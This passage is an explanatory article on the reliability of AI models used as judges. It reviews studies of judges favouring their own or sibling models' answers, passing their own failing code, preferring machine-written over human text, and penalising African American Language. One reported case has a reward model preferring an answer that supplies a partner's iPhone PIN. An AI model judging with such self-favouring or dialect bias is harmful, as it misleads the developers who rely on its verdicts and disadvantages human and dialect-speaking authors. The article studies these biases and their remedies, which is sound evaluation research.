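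The average of 1.22 is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If every judge raises its own answer by d places, each of the other seven drops by d/7 on average, and the measured bias is d + d/7. A measured bias of 1.22 then means that judges raised their own answers by about 1.07 places.

Ansari and colleagues tested several possible causes of self-preference. When models judged 100 of the questions without the five criteria, the bias was still +1.26, so the rubric wasn't causing it. When every answer to 200 questions was labelled with the name of its model, the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Length had a large effect on ranks, and a doubling in length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, but length didn't consistently explain self-preference. Models favoured their own answers less when these were longer than usual,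 but in the consultations they favoured their own longer conversations more.

The study can say something about relatives too. The two judges from each developer ranked that developer's answers 1.27 places higher than the six other judges did. This figure mixes a judge's view of its own answers with its view of its sibling's, and Ansari and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate the two. The averages do allow a rough estimate, though. Let x be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, compared with judges from other developers, and let y be the number by which it raises its sibling's. Then:

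(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation subtracts y/7 because one of the seven other judges is the sibling. The solution is x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2, so the judges seem to have favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. These figures are averages over four developers and may not hold for each of them.

All of these figures compare judges with one another rather than with an outside standard, because the doctors' review of the answers is still incomplete. If GPT-5.6 Sol rewards a quality that the other seven judges overlook, and its own answers have that quality, it will have a high Answer Rank Bias even if doctors would agree with its rankings. But all eight judges favour their own answers, and they can't each have better judgement than the other seven. The result for the two GPT models also matters in practice, because OpenAI's models are the most common judges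 in medical benchmarks.

### Failures that a program can check

Code offers a firmer standard, since a program either passes a test or doesn't. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and then judge whether each program met each of 5,685 tests. Their measure looks only at failures:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

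A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, which seems very high and is hard to interpret without the two shares it compares.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 points |
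| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point |

The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 passes only 1.9% of other models' failures, so even a small increase for its own failures produces a large ratio. Llama 4 Maverick passes most failures from any model, so its ratio could never reach 2. Yet Maverick is more biased than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when bias is measured as the difference between the two pass rates. GPT-5 still has the largest difference of the 12 judges, so its bias is real, though the ratio exaggerates it.

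GPT-5 also failed only 337 tests, and a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, still far above 1. The published margin of error for the original figure, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats the 337 failures as independent, even though one program that misreads the problem can fail dozens of tests.

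Such a misreading might also explain much of the result without any favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging, so its own program looks correct to it. A relative with similar training could share the misunderstanding. This would fit the results for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which was even more lenient towards GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own.

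The evidence is much weaker for simpler criteria. On IFEval, whose prompts include instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and the higher of the two was 1.3. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but this is based on only 32 failures, seven of which it passed.

The shift of up to 10 points on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, is measured against the majority verdict of five judges, because no program can check the benchmark's criteria. The largest shift came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave itself almost 11 points too many after an adjustment for its general leniency. It also gave GPT-5 12.5 points too few, so it was a poor judge in general, and few people would use it for this task. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. GPT-5 would have come first anyway, by about eight points, but several models below it were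 only one to three points apart.

Pombal and colleagues then tested the two older explanations on their nine open models. Familiarity did not account for the bias in code, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity for a given judge. This isn't conclusive, because a quarter is a broad group and a judge's own programs may be among the most familiar in it. Recognition explained the bias better. The ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified a program as their own and 0.72 when they didn't. However, a judge may be more willing to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct to it, in which case the apparent correctness explains both the claim and the lenient verdict.

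### The judge's mistakes and other models' mistakes

If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may be fooled by anybody's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They first measure how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one from an opponent. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the opponent's answer, and measure again:

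excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

A judge shows self-preference only to the extent that it chooses its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models'. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' 42.1% of the time, a difference of 23.3 points.

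Roytburg and colleagues define their headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In their abstract, it is the share of total self-preference covered by the results that stay significant. In their introduction, it is the share explained by uncertainty on hard questions, and their conclusion accordingly treats the remaining 10.4% as real. Their main table supports the second definition. It lists the relative drop in self-preference that the control produces for each judge and dataset, and the drop averages 89.6% over the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries.

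The remaining tenth of measured bias is an overall figure that doesn't apply to every judge. Some drops exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, and these cancel out real self-preference elsewhere. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still show a statistically significant excess, when chance would produce about three.

The excess also tends to grow with model size. On MMLU it rose steadily through the Qwen2.5 series, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. On AlpacaEval it rose from about zero for the three smallest versions to 11.9 points for the 32B version. Most of the judges date from 2023 or 2024, so the 89.6% figure may understate how much self-preference remains in today's much stronger models.

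The news summaries gave the opposite result. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This casts doubt on the original finding, but perhaps less than the size of the difference implies. The replacement summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. A summary could also count as inferior if it was only slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

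### Judging choices instead of prose

Generated text carries a model's style, which is hard to remove without changing the content. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each made 30 selections, choosing 20 sentences each time from a pool of 200 that describe events, characters, settings and styles for a story. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

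The wording was the same for every model, but each model's selections still showed recognisable patterns. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. To separate merit from bias, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression:

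score = β₀ + β × own + judge + selector + selection

"Own" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how good each model's selections generally are, and the last term for repeated ratings of the same selection. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores, β was 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

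Because dropping judges after seeing the data can look selective, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the degree of self-preference vary by judge. The average self-preference was again not significant, but individual judges varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality they were rating. Some judges may therefore favour their own text while others rate it lower, even if the average is zero.

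### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae and colleagues then took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label than with the other, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. Six raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the other, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them for the "own" label and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other.

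The effect also appeared in ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it evidently doesn't make judges more generous on every criterion.

This seems to contradict the medical study, where names slightly reduced self-preference, but the labels were different. "Your own selection" directly identifies the model as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model recognises the name as its own, which it may not. Ansari and colleagues also had their judges rank eight answers side by side, which gives a label less influence than when a judge scores one text alone. Neither study tested these explanations. In the older experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the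 labels on two summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of articles but had no clear effect on the other.

### What the remaining bias consists of

All eight judges favour their own text in the medical study, but the average bias over story elements is close to zero. Both designs account for quality and strictness, and the models come from much the same generation. The most obvious difference is what the judges read. A medical answer has a tone, a layout and an order of points, while a list of ready-made sentences has none of these. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how models write.

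Judges may be favouring more than style, though. A list of story elements also contains no facts to get wrong and no sources to choose. If a model treats a firm recommendation in the first line as the mark of a good medical answer, it will write that way and reward others for doing so. This could reasonably be called either a style or a standard of quality. Models from the same developer probably share many such standards, which would explain why a judge rates their text almost as highly as its own.

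The results on code suggest that shared mistakes are a second source of this bias. A program's appearance does not affect whether it passes a test, yet GPT-5 judged 38% of its own failing programs correct. The control that Roytburg and colleagues use removes part of this effect by subtracting the judge's general weakness on hard questions. The medical study has no such control because nobody has yet marked its answers right or wrong. Some of the 1.22 places may therefore come from judges overlooking their own errors.

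None of these explanations requires the judge to identify the author. The best evidence that authorship itself matters is the effect of the labels, and there the judges responded to the authorship stated in the prompt, whether or not it was correct.

The direction of the bias isn't settled either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, led by LongCat-Flash-Chat at +0.31, and nine clearly favoured other models' answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.23.

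The subtraction corrects only for position bias. It can't remove general preferences for length or style, as Yang and colleagues believe it does, because over all pairs of outside answers the baseline is always half the rate of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them will still appear to favour itself, and one that prefers a style it doesn't use will appear to favour others. The claim that the answers are of equal quality also rests only on the verdicts of two other models. The negative scores do show, however, that judges don't always prefer their own writing.

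### Hiding names, changing the form and barring self-judging

Hiding the author's identity takes no extra work and prevents the label effect. This matters most when a model revises its own drafts, because the prompt often labels the draft as the model's own. But blind judging does not guarantee impartiality, since the medical judges favoured their own text without seeing any names.

A developer could also have a third model rewrite all the answers in one style before the judge sees them. This should help if style is the main source of the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also treats response style as one of two things to change, the other being the data used in the later stages of a model's training. The rewriting must not change the content, which is hard to guarantee. It also can't correct a misunderstanding that the judge shares with the model that wrote the answer, because the wrong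 answer will still match the judge's own mistake after the style changes.

Another approach is to split up the judge's decision. Yang and colleagues had judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among judges with a large bias. However, the comparison prompt asked for separate scores instead of a choice between two answers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from splitting up the decision. More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce the bias consistently. Pombal and colleagues found that on IFEval it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced excess self-preference for some models and increased it for others, notably the Qwen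 models.

The most direct remedy is to bar a model from judging its own answers. If models favour their siblings nearly as much as the estimate above suggests, the ban has to cover every model from the same developer. A ban can also introduce a new unfairness when the models being compared judge one another. Suppose eight models write equally good answers, seven of them give every answer 4 out of 5, and the eighth gives every answer 3. If no model scores its own answers, the eighth model's answers average 4.0, while every other model's average (6 × 4 + 3) / 7 ≈ 3.86. The eighth model ranks first because it is the only one whose answers don't receive a 3 from the strict judge. Subtracting each judge's average score from its scores before combining them solves this particular problem.

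A judge from a developer whose models are not being compared avoids both difficulties, and using several such judges can reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences. But even these judges may not be wholly unrelated to the models they assess. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models probably have something in common, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on each other's output.

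## Do judges treat human authors, dialects and languages alike?

Using a judge from an outside developer protects one company's models from favouritism towards another's, but it doesn't help human authors who compete with models if every available judge favours machine prose. People can also lose out because of the dialect or language they write in, and the judge's errors then harm a student or a small trader instead of distorting a model's benchmark score.

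### Human and machine writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models from 2023 and 2024 choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human advert to a list of features, and each model wrote a new advert from the title and that list. For papers, the models wrote an abstract from the full text, with a word limit because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. The judge saw each pair in both orders and recommended one product, paper or film from it.

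Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written description.

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

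Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between models' and people's preferences as bias. By this measure, the bias is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product adverts and zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries. With six raters per category, the smaller gaps could easily change in a larger study, but the product gap is probably too big to disappear.

The judge was recommending a product, and both adverts described the same one, so neither choice was a better product, even if GPT-4 writes better adverts. The film results are harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, and the two summaries may have contained different information. Treating people's choices as the strongest preference that good writing could justify also assumes that people notice everything useful in a description, which they may not.

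If the preference is real, people who can't afford a good model or don't want to use one are at a disadvantage wherever a model sorts applications or offers. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax".

### A shared taste

Position bias can hide a preference for machine text. In an example from the same paper, a judge picks whichever description comes first in 80% of comparisons, and in the other 20% it picks the machine-written one 90% of the time. When each pair is shown in both orders, the judge chooses machine text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks almost neutral.

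Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found that presentation order decided 72% of Llama's verdicts when it compared its own product adverts with human ones. Overall, Llama chose its own advert only 63% of the time. The verdicts decided by order split evenly, so Llama must have chosen its own advert in about 96% of the rest.

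The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so Żatuchin could test whether each model preferred its own text. Żatuchin adjusted for how much all the judges liked each writer's text and how strongly each judge favoured machine text. Models then chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an error range of −0.8 to 4.6. On products, every judge chose GPT-4's adverts over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Barring models from judging their own work would therefore have barely helped the human authors.

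This doesn't contradict the medical study in which all eight judges favoured their own answers. Models wrote every answer in that study, so a general preference for model-written text would have helped all the answers about equally and had little effect on the comparison.

### When machine text loses

In essay marking, AI judges seem to have the opposite bias, against AI-written text. The human markers in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave human-written essays an average of 66.2 and AI-written ones 66.4. If the human marks are right, a fair judge should also score the two groups about equally. The AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower scores in nearly every condition, and their marks for those essays were further from the human marks. The bias may differ because marking an essay is a different task from recommending one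 of two adverts, but neither study tested this.

The same study included computer code written by students and by AI, but there the human markers rated the AI's work much lower, at 40.7 out of 70 compared with 64.3 for the students' work. The AI markers' errors were smaller on the AI-written code, though this may only be because that code's scores covered a narrower range.

Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), which found that LLM judges may favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style. The length corrections described earlier could remove some of that preference, but not the part that comes from style.

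The clearest sign of a fault would be a judge preferring machine work to better human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, gave six current models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, yet models preferred their own output to better human work.

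*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier report on Epoch's tasks, gives an example of what "better" can mean here. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple one. A judge that rewards the amount of information would choose the wrong chart. Hong's finding is hard to explain as good taste in the judge, since the human work was better by an explicit standard. However, the models were assessing their own output, so the cause could be self-preference, a general preference for machine work, or both.

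### The same answer in another dialect

Laurito and colleagues suggest that some of the bias against human text may be a familiar social bias. Human writing sometimes carries signs of the author's race, class or nationality, and machine writing mostly doesn't. A direct way to test for this is to write the same content in two dialects.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers and give each new answer a score, which developers use to train chatbots. The results may not apply to prompted judges, which, unlike reward models, receive instructions and explain their verdicts.

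The researchers took 1,843 of RewardBench's answer pairs and converted all the text to AAL with rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 reward models then picked the better answer less often. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Small changes in grammar sometimes reversed an important verdict. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

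Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with moderate to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03). But results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people. Six models clearly preferred mainstream English, nine clearly preferred AAL and two showed no clear difference.

Awkward conversions may explain part of the contrast. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, students who spoke AAL rated the converted texts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising odd English as well as the dialect. This may also explain part of the 4-point drop in accuracy. The human-written pairs don't cleanly isolate the effect of dialect either, because they came mostly from Twitter and the models scored them without a prompt, which is not how reward models are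 normally used.

The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what those speakers want, and Mire and colleagues say future work should involve them in deciding.

### Does skill in English carry over?

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* that how much Korean a model knows is a poor guide to how well it judges Korean text. They wrote 90 Korean instructions, many of them about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen people scored the answers from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each answer. Twenty LLM judges then scored 2,506 of the answers and chose the better one in 818 pairs.

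Son and colleagues used RewardBench, which measures skill at judging English text, and a set of Korean exam questions to predict how well each judge would do. After adjusting for model size, the RewardBench score significantly predicted performance at both scoring and comparing pairs, while the Korean exam score added almost nothing. They conclude that much of judging skill doesn't depend on the language.

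The comparison covers at most 20 models, though, and individual models don't always fit the pattern. EXAONE 3.0, a small model trained on both Korean and English, chose the better answer in 81.9% of pairs, and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B did so in 82.1%. These pairs were fairly easy to judge, because one answer always had a human score above 3 and the other had 2 or less. On direct scoring, EXAONE's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the human ones, compared with 0.24 for Llama's. Training on Korean may therefore help with direct scoring, the harder task.

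This also doesn't show that judges treat the two languages equally. If every judge were 15 points less accurate in Korean than in English, the best English judges would still be the best Korean ones, and the prediction would work just as well. Testing for equal treatment requires the same questions and answers in both languages, with the right verdict known for each.

Son and colleagues built a small set of that kind from science and geography questions, and judges struggled with the hard questions in both languages. They also had people add false facts and cultural mistakes to good Korean answers, and the judges often failed to lower their scores. So a judge may recognise a well-organised, relevant answer in a language it barely trained on but miss a false claim about the country where people speak it. This most affects users who rely on a system that such a judge has approved.

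### Why the usual corrections don't close these gaps

Judging in both orders and adjusting for length remove two influences on the verdict, but they leave any penalty for the author's dialect where it was. Suppose a judge scores answers like this:

score = quality + 1 if the answer comes first + 0.5 per 100 words − 0.6 if it is in dialect

Answer M is in mainstream English and has a quality of 7.0. Answer D is in dialect and has a quality of 7.4. Both are 200 words long, so each gets one extra point for length.

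| | Answer M | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| M comes first | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| D comes first | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Average of both orders | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Average without the length points | 7.5 | 7.3 |

D is better by 0.4 points, but M still wins by 0.2 after both corrections. Balancing the order makes things worse for D, which now always loses. In a single comparison with random order, D would have won whenever it came first, which is half the time. The same arithmetic applies if the 0.6 points are a penalty for human authorship or for writing in Korean.

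An ordinary check against human labels may not reveal the penalty either. As with the exam answers by native and non-native speakers, the overall agreement rate hides errors that fall mostly on one group, especially when that group is small. If 100 of 1,000 answers are in dialect, a judge that agrees with people on 70% of those and 92% of the rest still agrees on 89.8% overall. Evaluators can measure the gap only if they know which answers are in dialect.

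Average scores by group can't show that a judge is biased without human labels, because a low average for dialect answers could mean the answers were weaker. The labelled sample also needs enough answers from the smaller group to find the gap and correct it. A random 200 of these 1,000 answers would include only about 20 in dialect, and an agreement rate of 70% on 20 answers has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

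Matched pairs avoid the need for labels, but they depend on accurate conversion between dialects. Labels can hide the judge's bias if the raters share it. Mire and colleagues note that people who don't speak African American Language often perceive it as obscene or offensive. If such raters mark down the dialect answers, a judge that does the same will agree with them on both dialect and non-dialect answers, so its bias won't show up even when the labels record the dialect.

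## Does a reference answer make the judge more reliable?

The judges that missed false facts and cultural mistakes in Korean answers may have lacked the relevant knowledge. Swapping the order of the answers, adjusting for length and warning about bias don't supply that knowledge. A reference answer can help because the judge no longer has to work out the solution alone.

### Can a judge mark what it can't solve?

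*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open models as judges of paired solutions to maths problems, without reference answers. The models had to decide whether both, only one or neither of the solutions was correct. Llama 3.1 70B classified 90% of pairs correctly on school maths but only 61% on competition problems. The judges usually recognised when both solutions were correct and had the most trouble when both were wrong.

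When exactly one solution was right, the judges favoured the one from the generally better model. If the weaker model had the right answer, they often chose it less than 20% of the time. The study also reports that the skill of the judge and of the two competing models together explains 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. Each calculation covers a single judge, whose skill changes only between the three datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's skill. It mostly means that easy problems and strong competing models are easier to judge.

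*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well judges graded answers to questions they could solve themselves and questions they couldn't. It used the F1 score, which is high when a judge passes most of the correct answers and few wrong ones. On MMLU Pro, an exam across many subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% on the questions it had solved and 33% on the others. All 11 judges had lower scores on the questions they hadn't solved.

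Much of it could appear without any difference in skill, though. Suppose a judge always passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, its F1 is 93%. If only 20 are correct, as may happen on hard questions, its F1 is 51%. Lin and colleagues found that their judges did lean towards passing answers, and that solving and judging were only weakly correlated once they allowed for whether the answer was correct. They cite the JudgeBench paper, which introduced the set of pairs with one objectively correct answer and reported a strong correlation instead. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on that set in the spring 2026 tests of position bias, were also leading models overall. That fits the JudgeBench result but doesn't prove much, since a strong model tends to be good at both solving and judging.

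*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence because every pair in its main comparison has one correct and one incorrect answer. A judge's tendency to pass everything therefore can't explain a gap between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa with human experts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. The other four judges also did worse on the questions they had got wrong.

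A model can misjudge answers to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths question that GPT-4 solved when asked separately, but when it judged two models' answers to the question, it got the judgement wrong, apparently because the answers misled it.

### Comparing instead of solving

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) write the prompt as P = {x, a, r}, where x is the question, a is the answer under test and r is the reference. The judge J returns the verdict V = J(P). The prompt includes the reference as text, with an instruction to decide whether the answer agrees with it.

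In one of Krumdick and colleagues' questions, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The task is to work out how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. Suppose a model answers $3,000 and clearly explains that this is what the business paid in 2023. Without a reference answer, the judge has to apply the rule that the cost is spread evenly over the lease, and it will pass the answer if it would have made the same mistake. If the prompt includes the reference, the judge only has to compare $3,000 with $7,875.

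Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reference answer helps the judge, using ten maths questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged answers from two weak models in both orders, which gave 20 judgements. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them with the default prompt, in 6 when it reasoned first and in 3 when it had a reference answer. Ten questions are very few, but the drop from 14 to 3 is large.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a much bigger test. It has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. Judges marked each response separately, so guessing would be right half the time.

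| Judge | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |

The 8B Qwen model was far more accurate with a reference answer than the 235B one was without it. Adding a reference can therefore help more than using a much larger judge, provided that the judge is good enough to compare answers with the reference. The smallest Llama model was not, and a reference did not make it more accurate.

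Comparing a response with a reference answer can still be difficult. Yan and colleagues made a harder test set from 1,000 responses on which five capable judges had split three to two. Given the reference answers, the best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, judged 87.9% of the responses correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B judged 54.7% correctly. Since 709 of the responses are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The test puts Llama at a slight disadvantage because it was one of the five judges used to select the responses. Typical errors include rejecting a response because it lists the right values in a different order or leaves a formula unsimplified.

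These errors matter when the verdicts are used as training rewards. Yan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with several judges, all of which had reference answers. Judges that were more accurate on VerifyBench led to larger gains on maths tests, while weak judges could leave the model worse than before training.

### Where the reference comes from

Most of Krumdick and colleagues' questions come from a benchmark that financial professionals wrote from scratch. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write, clean and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 references and corrected them by hand. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers.

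The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts on pairs of answers to questions that the judge itself had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The human reference removed most of the disadvantage, so the judges had struggled mainly because they didn't know the answer, rather than because they couldn't compare a response with it. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them. These figures probably somewhat overstate the benefit of human references, because the experts had the same references when they marked the answers. An error in a reference could mislead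 both the experts and the judge, and they would still agree.

A model can write the reference, but a person should check it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. The first two figures are close enough that the difference may be due to chance. Checking an answer usually takes less work than writing one, but it doesn't provide a reference when the model gets the question wrong.

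With subtly wrong references, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the result with no reference. The judges mostly failed correct answers that disagreed with the reference, as their instructions required. References taken at random from other questions did much less damage (kappa 0.50), presumably because the judges could see they were irrelevant.

A judge that writes its own reference gains no new information. It may still benefit from committing to an answer before it reads the ones it has to judge, which could prevent the mistake GPT-4 made on the elementary maths question. On questions they had answered correctly, all five judges did better with their own answer as a reference, and GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions they had answered incorrectly, a self-written reference usually made things worse. Lin and colleagues found that self-written references raised the correlation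 between solving and judging by 0.35 on average. A developer who uses them can therefore choose a judge by its exam results with more confidence, but a higher correlation doesn't mean the verdicts are more accurate.

RevisEval creates a reference by having a model improve the answer under test. The judge then compares the original with the revision. The two texts share an approach and structure, so the judge is less likely to penalise the answer for being organised differently from someone else's. However, the model can miss errors when it revises. If it misses Answer B's false claim that dry fridge air makes bread stale, the claim will stay in the revision, and the judge will find that the answer and its reference agree.

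References can also bring back self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers with every kind of reference. The gap was particularly large when the judge wrote the reference itself or had none, and human-written references narrowed it. A reference written by a model related to one candidate could have a similar effect even if the judge is unrelated, because related models may make the same mistakes.

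Suppose Models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model related to A writes the reference answers, 10 of which are wrong, and the judge follows the references exactly.

| | Correct answers where the reference is right | Correct answers where the reference is wrong | Same mistake as the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 2 | 6 | 84 |
| Model B | 75 | 5 | 1 | 76 |

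The score adds the first and third columns, because the judge marks correct answers as wrong when they contradict a wrong reference. Model A leads by eight points even though the two models are equally good. Barring models related to A from judging wouldn't change this result, so a ban also has to cover writing the references.

### When the judge overrules the reference

This example assumes that the judge follows the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions with short factual answers and replaced each reference with a wrong one. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be Jens Lehmann, who is also a goalkeeper, or someone with no connection to football. The judge then marked two answers, one matching the new reference and one matching the old. It was told to treat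 the reference as correct, so it should have passed the first and failed the second.

The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the original references and with wrong ones drawn at random from other questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
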